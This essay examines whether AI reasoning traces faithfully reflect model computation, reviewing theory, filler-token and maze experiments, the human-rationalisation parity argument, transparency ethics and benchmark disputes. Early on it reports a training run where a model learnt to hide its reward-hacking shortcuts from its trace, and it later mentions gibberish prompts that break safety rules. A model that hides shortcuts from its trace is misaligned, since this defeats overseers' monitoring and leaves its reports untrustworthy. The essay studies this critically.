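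Researchers on both sides of the debate told Quanta Magazine that negative findings, especially from small open models, may not apply to the newest systems. A good result for an open model likewise does not show that a private model's traces are faithful.

### A penalty for admitting shortcuts

Developers can also make traces less informative by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's trace. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

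The model learnt to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty on traces, the frequency with which the model mentioned shortcuts stayed about the same.

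This was a small run, and Google did not use it to make any product. But the comparison run is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalty created an incentive for unfaithful traces. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their traces.

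## Whether the written steps have to make sense

A trace can help a model reach its answer even if no reader can make sense of it. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about whether a model's computation requires it to write anything before it answers. Researchers have studied the separate question of whether the text has to be readable and logically valid by giving models traces that are meaningless or wrong.

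### Following a ball under five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row, with a ball under the cup in position 1. Someone swaps the cups two at a time, and a model has to give the ball's final position. It can write down the ball's position after each swap.

| Positions swapped | Ball's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 |

Each line depends only on the previous position and the next swap, so the model can easily compute it in a single run through the network. A thousand swaps take a thousand lines, but later lines are no harder to compute than earlier ones.

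Without a trace, the model has to find the answer in one run. The network looks at all the swaps at once, but it has a fixed number of layers. It could save time by working out the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, then combining those results in pairs, and repeating this until one result is left. Each round halves the number of results, so 1,000 swaps take about ten rounds and a million take about twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly, but the number of layers does not grow at all, so for any network some list is too long for this method. Nobody has found a method for five cups that needs the same number of rounds however long the list is, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. (One does exist for four cups or fewer.)

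Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a trace adds in general, which depends on how its length compares with the length of the problem, *n*.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that yield to a fixed number of parallel rounds, a class called TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
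| About *n* | Also problems like the cups, which involve following something with a fixed number of possible states |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps up to a fixed power of *n* |

To prove this, they designed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step the machine takes. Let TIME(*t*) be the problems such a machine can solve in about *t* steps, SPACE(*s*) those it can solve with about *s* cells of memory, and CoT(*t*) those a transformer can solve after writing about *t* tokens. Then

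TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

So a transformer that writes *t* tokens can do at least as much as a machine can in *t* steps, but it can't do anything that requires much more memory than the trace provides.

Later work is consistent with this. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without a trace inside TC⁰, while an unlimited trace would let them simulate any Turing machine. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related finding by Li and colleagues that a trace can replace the extra layers that longer serial problems would otherwise need.

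These theorems describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights, which training may never produce. Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume a slightly modified transformer to get their positive results, and the claim that the cups need a trace rests on an unproved conjecture. The theorems also have little bearing on any one short problem, because a network with dozens of layers might be able to follow several hundred swaps in a single run.

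Writing helps because information never passes back from later layers to earlier ones within a run, but a written "3" goes in again at the first layer. The trace for the cups therefore has to carry the ball's position, and a mistake in it would spoil every later line. But the trace doesn't have to be readable. The model could write "apple" for position 1 and "Tuesday" for position 2, as long as it always used the words in the same way.

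### Dots in place of steps

Identical dots can't record where the ball is. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a transformer given dots stays within TC⁰ as long as the number of dots is at most a fixed power of *n*. Dots can still help with problems that divide into many small parts, because the network can work on a different part at each dot.

Pfau and colleagues tested this with a puzzle about lists of numbers. The puzzle is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every column, keeping only the last digit of each sum. The answer is yes for 01, 10, 73 and 27, because the last three numbers add up to 10 in both columns. A list of 12 numbers contains 220 trios but only 66 pairs. The network can add up one pair at each dot, then check in a later layer whether any third number brings that sum to zero.

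The experiments used small models of 34 million parameters, trained from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of 12, models that answered immediately were right 66 per cent of the time, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. Models with dots were right every time. On a second puzzle, accuracy was 78.7 per cent with no intermediate text, 93.6 per cent with dots and 95.1 per cent with written steps.

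To learn this, the models needed examples of a method that could run in parallel, so half of their training examples contained the sums of the pairs written out. Models trained only on dots did no better than models that answered immediately. The same was true, with rare exceptions, of models whose written examples used a serial method, in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5, gained nothing from dots on ordinary questions.

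Some larger models now benefit from filler text without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put dots or a counting sequence between the question and the answer and tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion). On small systems of equations, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 31 to 61 per cent and Kimi's from 18 to 36. DeepSeek also improved from 54 to 72 per cent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" Another large model, Qwen 3, gained a little on one task and nothing on addition.

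Brauer and colleagues then examined the models' internal activity at the dots. On questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6), they could read the first number from the activity at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the total just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, the two numbers were still there but the total was missing. In another test, they copied the activity at the dots from one problem into another. The first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, and in 13 per cent of cases the model gave it as its answer. The model was therefore taking sensible steps that its text did not show.

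When DeepSeek wrote out its working for the equations in words, each value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. This is partly inevitable, because a network has to compute a token before writing it. But the values did not all appear at the start, which suggests that the model was solving the equations as it wrote.

### Traces from the wrong maze

Dots have no content that could be false. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) went further and trained models on traces that were wrong. They are in Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, and their results are among the main evidence for his view that traces are "mumblings".

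The task was to find a path through a maze on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. The correct traces came from A\*, a standard search method that gives each square a score,

f = g + h,

where *g* is the number of steps from the start and *h* is the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A square five steps from the start, and three columns and four rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. A\* always explores the square with the lowest score next. The trace lists each square when the search first reaches it and again when the search explores it, so a program can replay the trace and check every step. Nobody can do that reliably with pages of English.

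Valmeekam and colleagues trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models learnt from correct traces. Others learnt from shuffled traces, so each maze came with a trace of the search through a different maze, followed by its own correct path. The mazes either branched without loops or had randomly placed walls, and the researchers tested each model on new mazes of the kind it had trained on. The table shows the percentage each model solved and, in brackets, the percentage of its correct solutions that followed a fully valid trace.

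| Traces in training | Branching mazes | Random walls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | Not reported |
| Correct | 79.9 (97.7) | 56.2 (81.1) |
| From other mazes | 83.3 (0) | 89.1 (0) |

The models trained on the wrong traces did slightly better on branching mazes and much better on mazes with randomly placed walls. They had learnt to write a well-formed search of a different maze from the one they were given, often moving through walls, and then to give a correct path through the real one. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then recovered as the shuffled proportion increased. They concluded that consistency in the training traces matters more than correctness.

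Models trained on correct traces still produced some invalid ones. For the model trained on mazes with random walls, 81.1 per cent of correct solutions had a valid trace. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths raised this model's success rate from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell to 43.4 per cent. That share stayed at about 98 per cent for the model trained on branching mazes, so this kind of training does not always make traces worse.

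However, a trace can run to thousands of tokens, and a single error makes the whole trace invalid. For the models trained on correct traces, the most common first error was a badly formed line. A trace with that kind of error may still describe most of the search correctly, unlike a trace of the wrong maze.

Valmeekam and colleagues also tried the experiment on Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on ordinary text, and described the results as largely consistent with the others. I read them differently. All three versions solved nearly all the branching mazes like those in their training. On unfamiliar mazes with long corridors, the version trained on correct traces solved 99.3 per cent, the one trained on wrong traces 76.6 per cent, and the one trained without traces 78.2 per cent. Correct traces therefore added 21 points to training on the answers alone, and wrong traces added nothing. On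 cave-like mazes, correct traces beat wrong ones by 53.4 to 38.1 per cent, but the version without traces did best, at 61.5. All these figures are harder to interpret because Qwen may have seen maze problems before.

The small models show that a trace can help without making sense, but its meaning may still matter in a model that has learnt from meaningful text. In the shuffled training data, the trace never had anything to do with the maze, so using its content would not have helped the small models. A large language model has learnt from trillions of words in which earlier sentences usually bear on later ones. For example, when Lanham and colleagues put a false figure in their model's trace, the model used it.

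### Steps in vectors instead of words

A model can also keep a record of its progress without writing any text. Normally, a network turns the vector (a long list of numbers) at its last layer into one token, and only that token goes back in at the first layer. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues trained models to feed the vector itself back in. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry at most about 16 bits (log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6), and a vector of several thousand numbers can carry far more. According to *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026), this method can do better than written steps on tasks that involve exploring several options and backtracking.

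Such a model could follow the ball under the cups, because each run can start from the previous run's result. It does the intermediate computation that the theorems require, but it writes no sentences that anyone could check.

Wang argues that researchers should treat internal states as the main place where reasoning happens in ordinary language models too. He compares three explanations of why traces help: the meaning of the text matters, the changing internal states matter, or extra computation helps whatever form it takes. Most earlier experiments could not separate these explanations, because asking a model to write steps changes the text, the internal states and the amount of computation at once. Wang compared methods that targeted each of the three, while keeping total computation about equal.

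| Task | Most successful target | Lead over the next best (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | Internal states | 1.9 |
| Questions that required a written search plan | Text | 2.3 |
| Harder mathematics | Amount of computation | 3.4 |
| Programming | No clear winner | 0.6 |

On the school problems, Wang also disrupted the internal states that seemed to carry the solution. This did 8.6 percentage points more damage than a comparable sham disruption. Corrupting the text while preserving those states did 4.9 points less damage than disrupting the states while preserving the text. On the questions with a search plan, corrupting the text did 1.9 points more damage than disrupting the states.

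The title of Wang's paper claims more than these results support, since internal states came out ahead on only one of the four tasks. The paper itself offers the view only as a default that further experiments could overturn. The contrast in the title is also partly false, because all of a transformer's computation takes place in its internal states, even when it writes a perfectly faithful trace. With the cups, the network works out each new position internally and the text passes it on to the next run, so the reasoning needs both the internal states and the text.

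### Kambhampati and Bubeck on what traces are

In Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper that appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, the Arizona group argues that nobody should regard traces as thoughts. It proposes that a trace is an addition to the prompt which the model has learnt to make for itself. For a task *T*, there may be some extra text *A* such that

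P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T alone).

This inequality can hold even if *A* is meaningless. Strings of gibberish can make some models break their safety rules, so text can affect a model without making sense to people. But the inequality also holds for a sensible trace, so it gives no reason to think that most traces are meaningless.

Kambhampati thinks a trace helps a model retrieve material from its training, which he calls "approximate retrieval". He told Quanta Magazine that he doubts a model would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, because that is "a much harder task than just guessing the solution". This is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but guessing is the harder task when a model has to track five cups through a thousand swaps, and writing down each position makes that manageable.

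In their position paper, Kambhampati and colleagues also object to how DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 reasoning model, interpreted the word "aha" in R1's traces. A person who says "aha" may have just changed their mind. They argue that a model has no such internal state to change, and that its next run differs only in having one more token to read. But that doesn't rule out a change inside the network before it writes the word. Boppana and colleagues sometimes found such a change, but not consistently. That inconsistency, rather than the lack of an internal state, is why an "aha" is weak evidence of a sudden insight.

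Kambhampati and colleagues also worry that traces can mislead users. In one of their experiments, people who could not check an answer themselves were more likely to accept a wrong one if they also saw the trace or a summary of it. The researchers recommend checking the solution and ignoring how convincing the trace sounds. They accept that a trace can have a meaning people can understand, but think that this may be an accident of training on human writing and that users can't rely on it.

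Bubeck thinks the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a person would. When Quanta's reporter asked whether it had used outside help, such as checking its work in Lean, he replied that "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". He has little patience with the sceptical papers, and said one group's negative results on puzzles came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

If he means by this comparison that the trace reads like a mathematician's working, he may well be right, but a trace written after the fact could read the same way. If he means that the process inside the machine is like a person's, a readable trace is not enough to show it. Psychologists still disagree about how people solve a syllogism, and Poincaré could not say how his best idea had come to him.

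The proof does count against the most dismissive view of traces. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model could not have retrieved the whole solution. A long, original proof also depends on many intermediate results, which a model without outside tools has to pass from one run to the next through what it writes, and a row of dots could not carry them. The trace probably carried much of the mathematics, most likely in ordinary mathematical language, since the model had learnt mathematics from human writing. Kambhampati could still be right that the model found the pieces by something like retrieval, because later steps could have used them wherever they came from.

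OpenAI could test part of this by changing an important intermediate result in the raw trace and letting the model continue. If the proof then failed, or the model corrected the error, that would be good evidence that it was using the mathematics it had written. If the model produced the same proof with no sign of the change, Kambhampati's account would be more plausible. Outsiders can't run this test without the raw trace.

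## The argument that people rationalise too

Defenders of language models have a ready answer to the evidence about unfaithful traces, which is that people misdescribe their own reasoning as well. The students who judged the libel case misremembered their first opinions, but they were surely reasoning about the case. Written out in full, this *parity argument* has three premises and a conclusion:

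1. People reason.
2. The reasons people give are often not the ones that moved them.
3. Nobody can require machines to meet a standard that people fail.
4. Therefore, unfaithful traces do not show that models fail to reason.

### What Hinton and Masley claim

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, has said something close to the second premise. In *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes him as saying that confabulations "are exactly what people do, we do it all the time".

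Hinton also thinks that logical reasoning rests on older abilities. In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Mounk, he divided human thinking into deliberate, step-by-step reasoning and effortless intuition. He thinks early AI researchers, who started with step-by-step reasoning, should have started with perception, movement and analogy, which people share with other animals. As an example, he asked which of two absurd claims seems less absurd: that all dogs are male and all cats female, or the reverse. He said that most men in his culture immediately pick the first, because their idea of a dog has more in common with their idea of a man. "You cannot explain that with logic," he added. He still counted logical reasoning as part of human thinking, but said that it "comes next".

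The writer Andy Masley goes further in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026). He claims that human thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that current models seem to have the qualities "necessary and sufficient for real thinking and understanding". He does not claim that models have minds like ours or can do all the thinking that people can. He points out that he can still think even though he can't think as Einstein did.

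Masley believes people resist his view because they mistakenly picture the mind as having an inner observer that watches thoughts go by and cannot be wrong about them. In an earlier post, *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, he called introspection "just another informed guess about the world our brains make" and compared it to inferring what someone else is like from their behaviour. That comparison goes too far, because people can be wrong about their own minds and still know more about them than an outside observer does, as the study of homes and films showed.

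### Testing the premises

Almost everyone would agree that people reason, but they might disagree about what makes that true. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, suggests that people have words such as "reasoning" partly because they notice a difference in themselves between really thinking something through and going through the motions. If the word refers to that inner difference, writing like a person is not enough to show that a model reasons. Masley would answer that machines can do things that only living creatures once did. Nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts, for example. The comparison works if reasoning, like lifting, is defined by what it achieves, but that is the point in dispute.

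The second premise is true in some situations and false in others, as the studies of stockings and of rented homes show. But it doesn't have to be true often for the argument to work, because one person who reasons and then misreports their reasoning is enough to show that reasoning does not require an accurate report.

The example has to involve reasoning, though, and the most famous ones may not. Someone who picks the prettier of two faces in four seconds may not have reasoned at all, in which case a false explanation of the choice shows nothing about whether people can reason and then misreport their reasoning. The libel case is a better example because those students weighed conflicting arguments before reaching a verdict.

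The third premise combines two claims, one of which is about what reasoning is. A single case of a thinker who reasons without reporting the reasoning faithfully refutes the rule that reasoning requires faithful reporting, and it would be arbitrary to keep the rule for machines alone. Gottlieb and colleagues make a similar point about errors. A teacher who sees a student draw a wrong inference concludes that the inference was bad, not that the student made no inference.

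The other claim, that people should not demand more of the machines they use than of themselves, is false. Most people make mistakes in long division, but nobody would accept a calculator that did. People also expect a smoke alarm to work all night, even if they would forgive a night watchman for occasionally dozing off.

On the first reading, the premises support the conclusion, but the conclusion only removes one reason for thinking that models do not reason. It gives no reason for thinking that they do, because something that does not reason also gives no faithful account of its reasoning. Evidence that models reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the problems they solve or the intermediate results that researchers have found inside their networks. Hullman calls the parity argument "bad logic" because it treats two kinds of report as equivalent when they look alike, with no solid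 reason to believe that similar processes produced them. Her criticism is right about anyone who concludes that models reason as people do, but it does not apply to the weaker conclusion in step 4.

### Reasoning is one thing and reliable reasons are another

Even if models can reason while their traces are unfaithful, it doesn't follow that we can rely on a model's stated reasons as we rely on a person's. People often make this inference, but if anything the premises count against it.

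Suppose a hospital found that its doctors' stated reasons were their real ones 70 per cent of the time, and that the same was true of a diagnostic model. Learning this would give a patient reason to be more careful with the doctors' explanations, but no new reason to trust the model's.

A model's trace comes before its answer, so its closest human counterpart is the working in a long multiplication, or the running commentary of someone solving DONALD + GERALD. People's record there is much better than it is for the explanations they give after making up their minds, which Nisbett and Wilson found so unreliable. The parity argument usually compares traces with these later explanations, but they are more like the account that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave of its addition when researchers asked how it had got 95. Under the closer comparison, the human record is less of an excuse for models whose traces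 are post-hoc.

### Differences that affect trust

The statistician Andrew Gelman objected to Hinton's view of people in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023). Gelman recognised in himself a shallow kind of thinking, trying to "autocomplete" an answer by matching patterns, but thought Hinton had failed to distinguish it from logical thinking. Hinton does distinguish them in the more recent interview with Mounk. Gelman's point still matters for trust, because a person who has answered without thinking can go back and work the answer out when asked. Models can do this too, but a reader can't easily tell whether a particular trace shows the model working out its answer or was written to fit an answer it had already reached.

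People can also be held responsible for what they say. An employer who invents a reason for dismissing someone may have to defend it in court. Boghossian thinks responsibility is part of inference. Even if he is wrong, responsibility matters for trust because it gives people a motive to be careful and honest. A court can hold a model's developer liable, which gives the developer a motive to test the model, but the developer did not write the model's explanation and may not know whether it is true.

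A track record can make up for some of this, and here machines have an advantage. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, Hinton discussed a model that decides which prisoners get parole. Researchers can freeze its weights and measure how much it discriminates. People behave differently when they know they are being measured, which he called the "Volkswagen effect", after the carmaker whose engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. A model with frozen weights could still respond differently to a prompt that looks like a test. Hinton's method also records only the model's decisions. To record how often a model's stated reasons are its real ones, researchers need another way to find the real ones, and for most answers they have none.

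Marcus replied to Hinton that human errors are very different from those of models. A model had once falsely said that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta, and he said he had never met a person who would make up such a thing except as a joke. People learn over a lifetime to discount one another's explanations. An interviewer expects a job applicant to give a flattering reason for leaving the last job, and knows what to ask next. But few readers would guess that a model tends to answer "no" when comparing the positions of a river and a salt flat, and changes the geographical facts it gives to support that answer.

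### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

Long before chatbots wrote out their reasoning, philosophers and lawyers argued about how open to inspection automated decisions on loans, insurance or parole should be. In three experiments, Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found that people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, even though judges, recruiters and doctors often don't explain how they reached their decisions. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports the researchers' explanation that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

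Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argued that the stricter demand on machines is usually unjustified. When a judge explains a sentence, she gives reasons, and nobody asks her to describe what happened in her brain. She may say how much weight she gave each factor, but the process that set those weights stays hidden, and she may be mistaken about it.

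Zerilli and his colleagues borrowed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by the design of the system, and by beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last of these taking the *intentional stance*. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her evening adequately without any neuroscience. Since people need only give explanations of this kind, Zerilli and his colleagues thought that machines should need only give the equivalent. An insurer's program might show a driver which factors raised her premium, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night.

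In 2018, a House of Lords committee took the view that no AI system should have a substantial effect on someone's life unless it can give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues objected that such a rule could keep out systems that decide better than people. Suppose an opaque program misses 5 per cent of tumours and a simpler, more transparent one misses 8 per cent. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, insisting on transparency would leave 30 more undiagnosed. Zerilli and colleagues wanted the demand for transparency to depend on the stakes, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. However, they accepted a higher standard for machines that could become far more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

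Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 with two arguments for holding machines to a higher standard than people. The first concerns design. On Lion Air Flight 610, a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, so an automatic system pushed it down, and 189 people died. It is accurate to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it, but this omits what the engineers needed to know, that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Explanations at the level of design would be useful for people too, but nobody can yet trace a person's beliefs and intentions to the wiring of the brain. Engineers can often examine a program's design, and they can change it, so Günther and Kasirzadeh hold them responsible for doing so.

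Their second argument is that some systems have no "beliefs" to report. A network that recognises dogs might depend on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅,

where each *x* is the colour value of one pixel. No everyday concept corresponds to this. An explanation in ordinary words would at best be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it captured what the network was doing.

Language models change this second argument because they can always produce an explanation in ordinary words. The difficulty is now knowing whether that explanation is true. Zerilli and colleagues offer little support for trusting a trace without checking it, since the insurance explanations they recommend come from querying the program from outside to see which factors change its output, not from the program's own account.

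In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that machines are as transparent as people, but he thinks the nature of their hidden processes is what matters. He calls people's hidden processes comparatively "stable, uniform, and safe" because they evolved slowly and in similar environments. Machines learn from very different data, with different goals, and change quickly. A biased official will probably be biased in familiar ways, but a program may discriminate, and hide it, in new ways. Its ability to give plausible reasons afterwards would then make this worse.

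Calling human judgement "safe" is generous, given what people have done to one another. Hill's contrast is also less sharp for language models than for the systems he had in mind, because language models learn from human writing and have picked up some human habits, and every copy of a model has the same weights. But a new version can have new habits, and a teacher would not have thought to look for two routes to 36 + 59.

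Hill, and Günther and Kasirzadeh, have the stronger argument. A program suffers no injustice when an inspector examines it more closely than he could examine a clerk, although the phrase "double standard" suggests unfairness. A strict standard harms the people who lose a better decision because of it, as in the tumour example, and the amount of harm depends on the case. Where a machine is easy to inspect, our inability to inspect a human brain in the same way is a poor reason not to do it. Training with rewards can also give models incentives to behave badly, contrary to the claim by Zerilli and colleagues that machines need no incentives to behave well because nobody can give them incentives to behave badly. In the Google training run that Dragan and Popa described, a misplaced penalty led a model to mention its shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them.

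### Asking people and models about their choices

Researchers have begun to measure how well models report their own reasons, using tasks that psychologists also give to people. For *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues worked with Adam Morris, who had led the study of homes and films. They assigned each of 100 characters one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing between flats. Each kind of option had five attributes, and they gave each one a random weight between −100 and 100. If Macbeth's weights were 80 for floor area and −60 for ceiling height, he would tend to prefer large flats with low ceilings.

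They then trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. The training data never included the weights. The researchers then had the models make new choices for each character and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

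| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained model reporting its own | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense cannot explain the results, because the weights were random, as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, and the original models scored near zero. The models also could not infer the weights from their earlier choices, which were in other conversations. In the practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Practice also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

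Plunkett and colleagues note that the best figure for people is about 0.80, from the study by Morris and colleagues. This is not quite comparable with the figure for the models, because people had nine attributes to report on and no practice with the correct answers. The human figure is also an average of separate correlations for each person, while the models' figure pools all the characters.

*Worth the Weight* compares people and models more fairly by giving both the same task. It used a method that Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had developed for people in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. In their first study, participants looked at 14 sets of three imaginary homes that differed on six attributes, and picked one home from each set. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, both by rating its importance from 1 to 9 and by dividing 100 per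 cent among the six. They were told to recall the weights they had used, not to decide afresh what mattered to them. A statistical model estimated each person's real weights from the choices, allowing for preferences such as wanting a home that is neither too small nor too large.

The new research involved 436 people and two rounds of models. In the first, ChatGPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs. In the second, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were at least as accurate as people. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the results probably understate what current models can do.

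A model could do well on this task without any special knowledge of itself. Its training text contains a great deal about what buyers want, and if what it learned from that text guides both its choices and its reports, the two will agree. The random weights in the other experiment rule out this explanation, but training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have trained it to describe Macbeth's preferences, without its ever examining how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes a more direct way to study a model's capacity for introspection, in which researchers have the advantage of knowing which "thoughts" they injected into the model.

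These experiments give the parity argument a measured comparison between models and people in place of a loose one. Models can sometimes report what drives their choices about as well as people can, so it is wrong to assume that their stated reasons are always invented. But the models were asked for those reasons directly, and a model that can name an influence when asked may still leave it out of its trace, as many did with the planted hints.

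The results also don't transfer directly to a long proof. Researchers can estimate a model's preference for large homes and compare it with the model's report because the preference is a single number that affects many choices. Each step in a proof may occur only once, and what matters is how it depends on particular earlier steps. Asking a model how heavily it weighted each line would not reveal whether it used line 40 to reach line 200.

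## Answers, checked steps, stability and defence as standards

Even if a reader can't tell whether a model used line 40 of a proof to reach line 200, they can still compare the conclusion with a known answer, check each line, give the model the same problem in different words, or question it about what it wrote. These tests measure different things, so a model can pass one and fail the rest.

### Correct answers

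Comparing a final answer with a known correct one is the easiest test to run. A program can do it thousands of times without anyone reading a trace. Problems arise when people treat the score as a measure of how well a model reasons, as they did in a dispute that began in June 2025.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and used a program to check every move. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The solver may move only one disc at a time and may never place a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the minimum. In the other puzzles, models had to swap two rows of counters, ferry pairs of people across a river in a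 small boat, and restack blocks.

All five reasoning models did worse as the puzzles grew, until they solved almost none. Near that point they also began to write shorter traces, although they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues then put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but the models still failed at about the same number of discs. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems.

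In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. The clearest fault was in the river puzzle, which has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. The Apple team had marked models wrong for not solving it. This mistake doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

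Lawsen also argued that models ran out of output tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi needs roughly 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens, so a 64,000-token limit allows up to 12 discs. But most models failed before nine discs, and eight discs need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models were stopping before they reached the limit. Some had written that they would stop "to avoid making this too long".

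In a small trial, Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that they could state the method, but the program is short and appears in many textbooks, and stating a method is different from carrying out its 32,767 moves without error. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus quotes Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers at Apple, as saying that his team had given the models the method and they still could not follow it.

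Marcus sided with Apple but admitted that many people also go wrong on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs. He argued that people invented calculators and computers because they make such mistakes, so a machine should do better. It is fair to demand that reliability, but a model's mistakes don't show that it wasn't reasoning, since a person who loses her place at move 180 may still fully understand the puzzle.

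Small errors add up over long lists. A model that gets 99.9 per cent of moves right, and never corrects itself, would finish eight discs 77 per cent of the time (0.999²⁵⁵) and ten discs 36 per cent (0.999¹⁰²³). But this can't be the whole explanation, because with a constant error rate the first mistake should come at about the same move however many discs there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with twelve.

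Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong" and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to run the tests again. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (April 2026) found sharp collapses in nine families of puzzles, but it tested older models such as GPT-5 Pro, so it does not contradict him. Current models have also helped to produce computer-checked proofs millions of lines long, which suggests they can keep a long series of exact steps in order. However, unlike the models in Apple's tests, they had a proof checker to catch their errors.

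Tal Linzen of New York University, whose laboratory found results similar to Apple's, said a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls this reasoning. This is a useful way to read the dispute, because Apple's scores measured whether models could produce long, exact lists of moves, and several weaknesses could have lowered those scores.

A high score can also mislead. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for right answers based on wrong reasons. They used 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. They asked for the rule as well as the finished grid.

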